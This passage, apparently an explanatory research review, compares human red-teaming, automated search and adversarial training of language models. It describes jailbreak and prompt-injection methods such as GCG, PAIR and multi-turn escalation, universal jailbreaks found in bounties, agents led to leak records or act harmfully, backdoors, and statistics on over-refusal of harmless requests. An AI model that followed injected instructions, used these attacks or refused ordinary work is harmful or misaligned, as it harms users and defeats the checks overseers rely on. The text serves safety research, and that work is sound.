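# Self-play, human red-teaming and automated adversarial training of language models compared

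## How can attacks be used to make a language model safer?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find and fix its failures. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, use it to look for harmful answers, such as instructions for a crime, and harmful actions, such as sending a user's private files to a stranger. When an attack succeeds, the developer can add it to the training data with the behaviour the model should have shown. Training on inputs that make the model fail is called adversarial training.

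The attacker is the person, algorithm or model that writes the inputs used in an attack. The model that receives them is called the defender if it is trained to withstand them, and the target otherwise.

### Why ordinary safety training leaves gaps

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it helps with most requests and refuses some. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two requests that share most of their words but need different responses. The model should refuse to write a program that deletes government files, but it should help write one that reads public government files.

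A developer can put both examples into the training data, and the model will probably handle both correctly afterwards. But its response to a request for the same destructive program in another language, or in the vocabulary of routine maintenance, depends on how it generalises. Ordinary users seldom encounter failures of generalisation because their requests mostly resemble the training examples. An attacker looks for these failures and can keep rewording a request until one turns up.

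Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called this problem mismatched generalisation, because the first stage of training gives a model abilities over a far wider range of inputs than its safety training covers. They named a second weakness competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request that makes the first two goals conflict with safety. Attacks based on these weaknesses succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including all 32 in a set based on the developers' own red-teaming.

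Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same gap. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, describe adversarially trained models that could refuse an elaborate computer-generated attack, yet might comply when someone merely translated or rephrased the request. They attribute this to the training data, since a small set of examples covers natural language poorly.

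### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input from the user that gets a model to give help it is trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. Someone else plants an instruction in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that diverts the model from the user's task. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to phishing. Prompt injection is mainly a danger for agents, which read a lot of text from strangers and can also send messages, run code or spend money.

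The right response to a jailbreak is also different from the right response to a prompt injection. A model should refuse a jailbreak or offer a safe alternative, but it should ignore an instruction planted by a prompt injection and finish the job, so a model that stops work at the first suspicious sentence has not really succeeded.

Authors use the term "prompt injection" differently. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's paper on an attacker model of that name, calls planted instructions "indirect" prompt injections. It also counts "direct" ones, in which the user tries to override instructions from the application's developer. OpenAI's figures for direct prompt injection therefore concern what a user types into a chat, and do not measure the danger from hostile web pages.

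### Deciding whether an attack worked

A judge decides whether an attack succeeded. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define the judge as a function that takes the original harmful request and the model's response and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. The judge can be a person or a simple word-matching rule, but it is usually another language model, because people cannot read millions of responses. Where training uses rewards, the judge sets them, so its mistakes affect what the attacker and the defender learn.

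The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the judge finds a failure. These two measures can give very different results. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1% and $K$ at 392, this is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison in which one attack method got 392 tries at each request and the other got one. The reported rates were 89% and 31%, but they do not show which method was better because the number of tries was so different.

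Attack success can be measured in different ways. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count a scenario as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds, while a chart in OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), averages over all attempts. Both measures are valid. The first suits a setting where an attacker can retry freely and needs to succeed only once.

Judges also make errors, and the errors do not cancel out. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is then

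$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose two models both fail half the time. On the first model's responses, the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe answers, so the measured failure rate is 60%. On the second model's responses, it catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe answers, so the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks clearly safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

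*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to attacks, and found that the judges' accuracy often fell close to chance. Attacks that generate thousands of candidates gained most from the errors, because the judge eventually mislabels a harmless response as harmful. Another automated judge had already flagged all the labelled responses as harmful, so they were hard cases. The result does not show that judges are wrong about half of all responses, but it is a good reason to distrust reported attack successes.

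A model can have a low attack success rate and still be useless. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *XSTest* that a model that refuses every request is perfectly harmless. They tested for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with 250 safe questions that sound unsafe, such as how to "kill" (stop) a running Python program. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%.

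*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) describes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts, as a frequent result of safety training. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 openly downloadable models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to toxic ones ($r = -0.03$). Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and the model with the highest rate still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of toxic prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures. These results do not contradict Kim and Kumar, whose claim is about what happens to a single model as its developer trains it harder to refuse. A comparison across different developers' models cannot show that. The audit does show that over-refusal doesn't guarantee safety, so anyone evaluating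 a defence has to measure both over-refusal and unsafe answers.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training is older than chatbots. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which tiny changes to a picture can fool, and its mathematical form carries over to text. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, state it for language models, and in simpler notation it reads

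$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a\in A(x)} L_\theta(x,a)\Big].$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $x$ is a harmful request, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over all the harmful requests that people might make.
- $A(x)$ is the set of all inputs the attacker can make out of $x$ while keeping its harmful aim.
- $a$ is one of those inputs, the attack that the model actually receives.
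- $L_\theta(x,a)$ is the expected loss. A response counts 1 if it gives the harmful help that $x$ asked for and 0 if it does not, and $L_\theta(x,a)$ is the average of that score over the responses the model might give to $a$.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The expected loss is the probability that the model complies with one particular version of the request. The maximum is this probability for the worst version the attacker can find. The outer average is taken over requests, and the minimum is taken over the model's parameters, to make that average as small as possible. In the example above, $x$ is the request for the file-deleting program, $A(x)$ contains every disguise for it, and training should make the model safe against the most effective one. The same structure works for prompt injection if a response has a loss of 1 whenever the model carries out the planted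 instruction.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces allows $10^{100}$ possible inputs of just twenty pieces. With images, an attacker can change every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the loss, but text changes only in whole steps, and an attacker usually has to run the model to see what each change did. Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation inside a training loop. Every practical method therefore approximates the maximum by finding some bad input and treating it as the worst one.

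The loss on the attacker's inputs during training is at most as high as the true worst-case loss, because the attacker may have missed the most damaging input. A falling loss may therefore mean that the defender has grown stronger, or that the attacker is too weak to find new damaging inputs.

Hu and colleagues point out that the outer average is also a source of error, because developers draw $x$ from a finite list of harmful requests rather than from everything people might ask. An attacker can search very thoroughly around each listed request and still leave whole regions of language untested.

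The formula also doesn't reward helpfulness, so a model can bring it to zero by refusing everything. Developers therefore train against excessive refusal as well. Akhondzadeh and colleagues penalise the model for departing from its earlier behaviour on harmless prompts, and Liu and colleagues train on harmless requests that the attacker has made to look dangerous.

### Four ways to approximate the worst input

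The main methods differ in who writes the attack, and in whether the attacker learns while the defender learns.

| Method | Who writes the attack? | Does the attacker learn while the defender learns? | What stands in for the worst input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | People | Only between rounds of training | The most damaging input people think of in the time they have |
| Automated search | A search algorithm | No | The most damaging candidate the algorithm tries |
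| Attacker trained on a fixed target | A trained model | No, the target stands still | An attack of a kind that has worked on that target |
| Joint training | A trained model | Yes, in the same run | An attack learned against a defender that keeps changing |

*ACEA* (2026), a paper on pitting attacking and defending models against each other, makes the same distinction between the last two rows. The boundaries are not sharp, however. Akhondzadeh and colleagues build a new pool of attacks against the latest version of their defender in every round, so the attacks keep up with the defender even though the algorithms that produce them never improve. *ACEA* also mentions Active Attacks, a system that falls somewhere between a fixed target and joint training because its attacker trains against a target that periodically becomes harder to break.

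Strictly, self-play means training one model jointly as attacker and defender, as in Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam. OpenAI also uses the term for GPT-Red, a single attacker trained against several separate defender models.

### Coverage and cost

Coverage is how much of the range of possible failures a method finds, including kinds that nobody listed in advance. The attack success rate does not measure coverage, because an attacker with a single trick that works in every scenario scores 100% but has found only one failure.

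Nobody has a full list of failures, so projects count something narrower. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated red-teaming for prompt injection, surveys what they count. One project, ASPIRE, counts distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment. Google's red-teaming process for Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but Google has published neither its categories nor any coverage numbers. Such counts give some indication of progress within a project but are of little use for comparing coverage between projects. They also depend on effort, since more attempts find more failures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by comparing methods under a fixed limit on queries to the target.

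Using attacks to make a model safer takes human hours, computing, and queries to the model under attack. It can also make the model less helpful, by causing it to refuse harmless requests or by weakening its other abilities. This loss is easy to overlook because it affects users after release, not the red team's budget.

Robustness can also be measured by the resources an attacker needs. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports how much computing an attack needs to reach a 50% risk of a harmful response, and records the amount as infinite if the attack doesn't reach that level within the budget. Microsoft's red team takes a similar view in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which says the practical goal of security is to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. An attacker model that lets a developer test at low cost would also let a criminal who got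 hold of it attack at low cost, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

### Finding a failure and repairing it

A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but the model is no safer until somebody changes something. Human red-teaming and training an attacker on a fixed target both produce a collection of failures, which the developer may or may not then repair. The repair need not involve training, since a separate classifier that screens inputs and outputs can block an attack without changing the model. Automated search can also stop once it has found failures, though developers can run it inside the training loop. Joint training of the attacker and target is designed to find and repair failures at the same time.

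A model can still be unsafe after training on good attacks. The usual method trains the model to give a fixed refusal to each attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues examined a model trained this way and found that its safety depended largely on the first words of its response. When they started a compliant answer for it, the model often continued to comply or produced nonsense. When they instead trained a model on its own responses under attack, it returned to refusing more often, though it still refused some harmless requests.

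Fixes also become outdated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep producing new ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *Second Key Update*, an earlier publication in the same series, that prompt injections succeeded about half the time against models released up to mid-2025 when the attacker had ten tries. Microsoft's team recommends repeated "break-fix" cycles of red-teaming and mitigation, and warns that a fix can introduce new risks.

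A handful of attacks is enough to show that a model is unsafe, but training it to be safer takes more. Wallace and colleagues observe that models trained on small collections of attacks quickly overfit to the patterns in them and stay vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. OpenAI says it automates red-teaming because the failures its human red-teamers find are valuable, but too few and too similar to train on.

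## What do human red-teamers do, and how do their findings reach training?

Human red-teaming ranges from crowdworkers who attack a chatbot for a dollar or two per conversation to biosecurity experts who study one model for months. In most exercises, the organisers choose which harm to test for, recruit people, give them access to a model to attack, grade the results, and make changes based on the successful attacks.

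### One exercise from start to finish

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming exercise at Anthropic in unusual detail. The exercise tested classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

The organisers began with a threat model, a description of who might do harm and what they would need from the AI. They worried about someone without scientific training who wanted to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That person would need detailed and correct answers to a long series of questions, and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. The organisers therefore asked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in the field. They wrote ten test questions that were safe to share with strangers.

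Anthropic recruited participants through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405 of them based on experience, free time and ethical judgement, and about 183 actively took part. It told them how the defence was built and let them use any technique. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions they got the model to answer. For most of the programme, they could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. They spent an estimated 4,700 hours, based on usage logs (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and submitted 113 reports.

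To grade the reports, the researchers had a model without safety training answer each question and made a checklist of the key facts in its answers. A grader model then scored each submitted answer against the checklist. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the answer from the model without safety training. No report passed on all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as that model gave, no report passed on more than five.

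Even the answers that passed were not always dangerous. In many of the best reports, participants had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or had drawn out a very long answer that scored points through its length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the participants had mostly exploited the grader rather than the defence. One apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a software error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. The prototype tested was also impractical, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.

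Organisers can use a successful attack to train a classifier as well as the chat model, or they can rewrite the policy that defines what is forbidden. Anthropic's classifiers learn from examples that a model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, so Anthropic can respond to a new kind of danger by changing the list and generating new examples. Sharma and colleagues also gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and had it write new attacks for the training set, which is one way to turn a few human ideas into many training examples.

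### Early attempts to retrain on human attacks

An earlier Anthropic project used crowdworkers' choices directly in training. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 people in the United States to talk to an AI assistant and try to make it say harmful things. At each turn the worker saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one. The worker thus had two chances to catch a failure, and the researchers could train on the comparison without defining harm.

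The workers made 38,961 attacks. Nearly half of them, 17,739, were on one large model. The researchers used comparisons of that model's responses to train a preference model, which gives higher scores to responses that people would probably find less harmful. They used its scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the assistant writes sixteen responses and the system keeps the two with the best scores. In reinforcement learning, the researchers train the assistant to write responses that score well.

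Workers attacked assistants that used rejection sampling, assistants trained by reinforcement learning, and two kinds that had neither protection. Assistants with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, though often because they gave evasive answers. Those trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as the models got larger, and the others did not. But this second result comes from the preference model's scores, which are not an independent check because the assistants had been trained to maximise them. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size.

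The attacks were also less varied than their number suggests. About 50 workers produced 80% of them. Anthropic paid most workers by the task, and some of them wrote one template and changed a word or two each time. Ganguli and colleagues found no attempts to get harmful computer code, although the models could write Python. The data also lacked successful role-playing attacks that their own staff had found.

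In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set the harder goal of using adversarial training to eliminate a failure almost completely. They chose a simple task in which a language model continues a story and a classifier is meant to block any continuation where somebody gets hurt. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

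The researchers collected attacks in three rounds and retrained the classifier on what they found:

- Contractors first wrote attacks by hand, which gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3, a language model, then paraphrased the handwritten attacks, and the researchers kept the versions that still fooled the classifier. This added 12,514 examples.
- In the last round, contractors used software that highlighted the words with most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements. They produced 4,904 examples, and partway through the researchers retrained the classifier on what they had so far.

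Retraining the classifier roughly doubled the average time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 minutes to 26 with the software and from 20 to 44 without it. The quality of the stories hardly changed.

The classifier showed no sign of improvement on ordinary stories, however. The researchers collected about 100,000 new examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of these. With so few misses, the test could hardly have shown a gain, but Redwood Research later wrote in a retrospective that adversarial training had neither reduced the rate of random failures nor removed the blatant ones. One researcher needed about 40 minutes to write a graphic description of a death that the classifier rated 99.9% likely to be free of injury.

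The retrospective attributed much of this to how the project used its contractors. They were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a vague reference to violence the day before. Many also found a simple trick and repeated it, because the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting the software-assisted attacks. Redwood suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the style of these attacks. It recommended collecting attacks in many small batches and retraining after each, so that old tricks would stop working and contractors would have to find new ones. Joint training takes this idea much further by updating the defender throughout the run.

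### Public challenges and government testers

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude protected by its new classifiers, in a contest with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 13,960 people took part, in more than 800,000 chats. The better-known figures of 339 participants and over 300,000 chats count only people who got past at least one question. Those 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the contest.

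Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of Anthropic's jailbreak challenge. Four entrants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. One had found a universal jailbreak, and another had found one that Anthropic considered borderline. The other two had used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

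The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told contestants at once whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the defence. Still, contestants found what participants in the private exercise had missed, in a similar number of hours.

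Government testers get much more access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave both bodies unprotected models, safeguards it had not yet released, design documents and a list of known weaknesses. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences. They also saw the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether a change had helped even when the attack still failed. Redwood's contractors got similar feedback from their software.

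Anthropic individually fixed some of the weaknesses that red-teamers found, but it restructured its safeguards after one universal jailbreak exposed a problem with a whole class of attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign of this kind, in which the classifier reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The researchers trained the classifiers on some of the human attacks. They kept about 7,000 other exchanges for testing, all from people whose attacks were not in the training data, so that a classifier could not do well simply by recognising one person's habits.

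Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the old system, and one in 198,000 queries to the final version. At the old rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 queries, so the difference could partly be luck. Across all three redesigned versions, they found eight in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This is better evidence of an improvement, although the questions and bounties also changed. The results also depend on who is attacking. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for one of the redesigned versions, with a lot of effort and some automated tools.

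Other developers have made similar arrangements. In May 2026 Microsoft announced in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it would work with CAISI on more systematic and reproducible methods for adversarial testing.

### Contests for attacking agents

Agents are harder to test than chatbots because someone has to build the inboxes, code and websites that the agent will use. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues built 41 test scenarios of this kind for a public contest in 2025, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The contest ran on the security company Gray Swan's Arena platform, with support from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute.

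In each scenario the agent had a harmless job, such as checking for urgent emails, and the participant controlled one piece of content that it would read. The participant tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action, such as marking a message about a critical deadline as read. The attack failed if the agent's final message revealed it. In most scenarios a program checked the action and a language model judged the message. Participants could see the whole conversation up to their attack, which real attackers usually can't, but they had only one turn to succeed. The organisers hid the models' names so that people would not all attack a famous one.

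In a contest for a share of $40,000, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to break 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts, so participants had not run out of working attacks when the contest ended.

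Many of the successful attacks were near copies of each other. One participant contributed 63 almost identical attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues also tried a sample of successful attacks on every model. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer would learn most from the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, but that group contained only 44.

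The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on openly downloadable ones, and gave the full data to CAISI and the UK institute. They planned to repeat the contest with new scenarios and models because a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection AI, lists further rounds up to August 2026.

Gray Swan's largest contest so far began in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that participants attack agents in closed test environments, and that the rules bar anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes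 attack models without their usual safeguards.

Microsoft is trying to involve a wider range of people in red-teaming through its External Red Team Alliance, which it announced in July 2026 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. One part of the alliance is a network of specialists who will join Microsoft's red-teaming when its own staff lack the necessary language, technical or regional knowledge. The other part funds 18 university laboratories on six continents. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026), and NYU (2026) reports the same amount. The universities can spend the money on any safety research they choose, so this part of the alliance may not supply Microsoft with attacks to train on.

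### What people add and what limits them

Experts can recognise a danger that nobody has yet written a test for. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity specialists. They started by working out which information was dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate it would have to be. They found that models sometimes gave expert-level answers, and Anthropic changed its training and added filters in response. Anthropic also used the specialists' knowledge to build automated tests that it could repeat on later models without calling the specialists back.

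Experts are also much more reliable than people without the relevant knowledge at judging whether an answer would help someone do harm. The checklist grader in the 2024–25 bounty gave points to long answers of little practical use, which a chemist could have told apart from useful ones. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their crowdworkers could tell working instructions for a weapon from nonsense. When they had several people rate the same 1,000 conversations, agreement on how well the attacks had succeeded was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

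People can also plan a long conversation and change course as it develops. Some participants in Anthropic's bounty started with innocent questions and became more direct over many turns. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier Gray Swan contest, shows an attacker getting another patient's medical records from an assistant over several turns.

Red-teamers do what the organisers pay them for. Crowdworkers paid by the task reused templates, and Redwood's contractors, asked for examples with low scores, wrote about borderline injuries. Anthropic's bounty paid out for answers with half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Sharma and colleagues note that participants might have found stronger attacks given a reason to continue.

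The work can also be unpleasant. Content moderators, who review what other people have posted, are known to suffer psychologically from repeated exposure to disturbing material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that red-teamers face a further risk because they help create the material, often by playing a role in a conversation. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers mostly said they enjoyed the task, but they could choose their own topics and avoid anything that upset them. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found hardly any empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming.

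Skilled attacks are expensive and scarce. At the rates Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers, an attack cost between $1.50 and $1.90. Anthropic's 2024–25 bounty paid about $92,000 for jailbreaks, or roughly $800 for each of the 113 reports, and none of those fully succeeded. The supply of people may also be shrinking. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, but Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot.

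Red-teamers have begun to automate parts of their work. Some participants in Anthropic's bounty used other language models to develop their attacks. The government testers built a system that improves an attack step by step, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into a universal one.

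## How does automated adversarial training work when only one side learns at a time?

An automated attacker can produce thousands of attacks in the time a person needs to write one, so a developer can keep attacking a model while training it. The developer can run a search algorithm inside the training loop, or train a second language model as the attacker while the target stays fixed, and then retrain the target on the attacks that worked.

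### Searching for attacks during training

Text is harder to search than images because it can only be changed by whole tokens, the words and word-pieces in the model's vocabulary. A language model turns tokens into numbers, so an attacker can still calculate a gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in those numbers on the loss. However, following the gradient may lead to numbers that match no token. The attacker can use the gradient to pick promising replacements for a token, but must then run the model on them to see which ones help.

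Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a well-known attack of this kind. It adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request and keeps swapping tokens in the string for others to make a chosen harmful answer more likely. The string usually looks like gibberish. According to *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, a GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

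*HarmBench* also introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which makes GCG fast enough to use in training. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks. At each training step it takes eight, improves each with five steps of search against the current model, and trains the model on the results. The attacks then go back into the pool, so the next search continues from where the last one stopped. Every 50 steps, R2D2 restarts a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. A run of 500 steps took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Building the run's 4,000 attacks from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

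The researchers applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B, an openly downloadable model. GCG then succeeded in 5.9% of test cases, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most resistant model. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request in ordinary English. Token search finds realistic attacks, because somebody could send any of them, but R2D2 explores only one narrow kind of text.

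### Perturbing the model's internal numbers

A language model's first step is to replace each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, as pixels can. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, therefore attacked the embeddings directly and left the tokens alone. Their main method, which they call CAT, minimises this loss:

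$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\Big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\Big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\Big[\log f_\theta(v\mid u)\Big]$$

- $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is a refusal, and $\hat y$ is a harmful answer to the request.
- $f_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to request $x$.
- $\delta$ is the attack, a small change to the embedding of every token in $x$. The attacker chooses it to make $\hat y$ as probable as possible, but may not move any embedding further than a fixed distance $\epsilon$.
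- The first term, the "toward" loss, rewards the model for refusing under attack.
- The second term, the "away" loss, penalises it for giving the harmful answer.
- The third term, the utility loss, guards against over-refusal by training the model to give a good answer $v$ to an ordinary request $u$.

The model could reduce the away loss without limit by making the harmful answer ever less probable, so the researchers add cut-offs that stop training from pushing either of the first two terms too low. R2D2 has the same three parts, with a slightly different away loss. The main difference is that R2D2 has to build $\delta$ from real tokens.

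CAT finds each perturbation in ten gradient steps. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 needs about 128 times as many passes through the model as CAT to make one attack, and at least 299 times as many for all of training. The second ratio may be too high, because they assume 2,000 training steps for R2D2, while *HarmBench* describes a run of 500.

Although nobody can type perturbed embeddings into a chat window, training against them also made small models more robust to attacks written in text. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against a CAT-trained version of Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, and on 40% against the R2D2 model. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned another model in a similar way but without the perturbations, it became no more robust. But they tested only 40 harmful requests, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and PAIR still succeeded often against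 two of the CAT-trained models.

Embedding training also covers a different set of attacks from the one that matters. The perturbation keeps the number of tokens the same and shifts each token's embedding only slightly, so it cannot reach a complete rewording or a translation of the request. Most of the points it can reach correspond to no text. A model can therefore resist every perturbation the attacker tries and still fail when a person rewords the request.

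Xhonneux and colleagues found a failure of this sort in models trained by either method. Most of the harmful requests in the training data were blunt commands, and the models had partly learned to refuse blunt commands. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered some harmful requests written in a different style. CAT-trained models refused far fewer harmless commands. *HarmBench* had reported only a small loss of conversational ability for R2D2, with a score of 6.0 against 6.5 for a comparable model, but most questions in that test did not resemble the training data.

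Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack deeper into the model. Each of the dozens of layers after the embeddings adds its results to a running list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream. Latent adversarial training perturbs these numbers partway through. They expected models to represent more abstract features there, so a small perturbation might have the same effect as thoroughly rewording the prompt. They perturbed four evenly spaced layers at once, pushing the model towards a specific harmful answer while they trained it to give a safe one.

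Sheshadri and colleagues combined latent and embedding perturbations with refusal training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests without attacking it. Before this training, attacks that start a harmful answer for the model succeeded 48.8% of the time on Llama 3 8B. Refusal training alone reduced this to 13.5%, and the combined method reduced it to 6.8%. Another attack, PAIR, succeeded 8.9% of the time before training, 14.3% after refusal training alone and 3.3% after the combined method. The model trained with the combined method still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones, but its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The true attack success rates may be lower, because the researchers estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks their automated judge counted as successful had failed.

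Their method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. Pass counts don't reflect how many passes a GPU can run in parallel, so they overstate the reduction in GPU time.

Latent training can also reach failures that nobody knows how to trigger. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which a text search is unlikely to find. Sheshadri and colleagues weakened backdoors without knowing the triggers, because they could push the model's internal state directly towards the bad behaviour. However, the perturbed state may not correspond to any possible input, and the developer gets no readable attack to learn from or to test on the next model.

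More recent work has tried to keep the speed of these methods while making the attacks more realistic. MixAT, a 2025 method, combines embedding perturbations with some attacks made of real tokens and takes about as long to run as embedding perturbations alone, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026). *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers some theory to explain why embedding training carries over to text, but the model it analyses has a single simplified attention mechanism and linear embeddings, which is a long way from a modern chatbot. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still gives the computation token search requires as the reason for perturbing embeddings and internal layers.

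### Training an attacker on a fixed target

Attacking one request doesn't make GCG better at attacking the next. A language model used as an attacker can learn from its successes, and it writes fluent text. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one to attack a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also a copy of Gopher, and a classifier judged each reply by estimating the probability that it was offensive.

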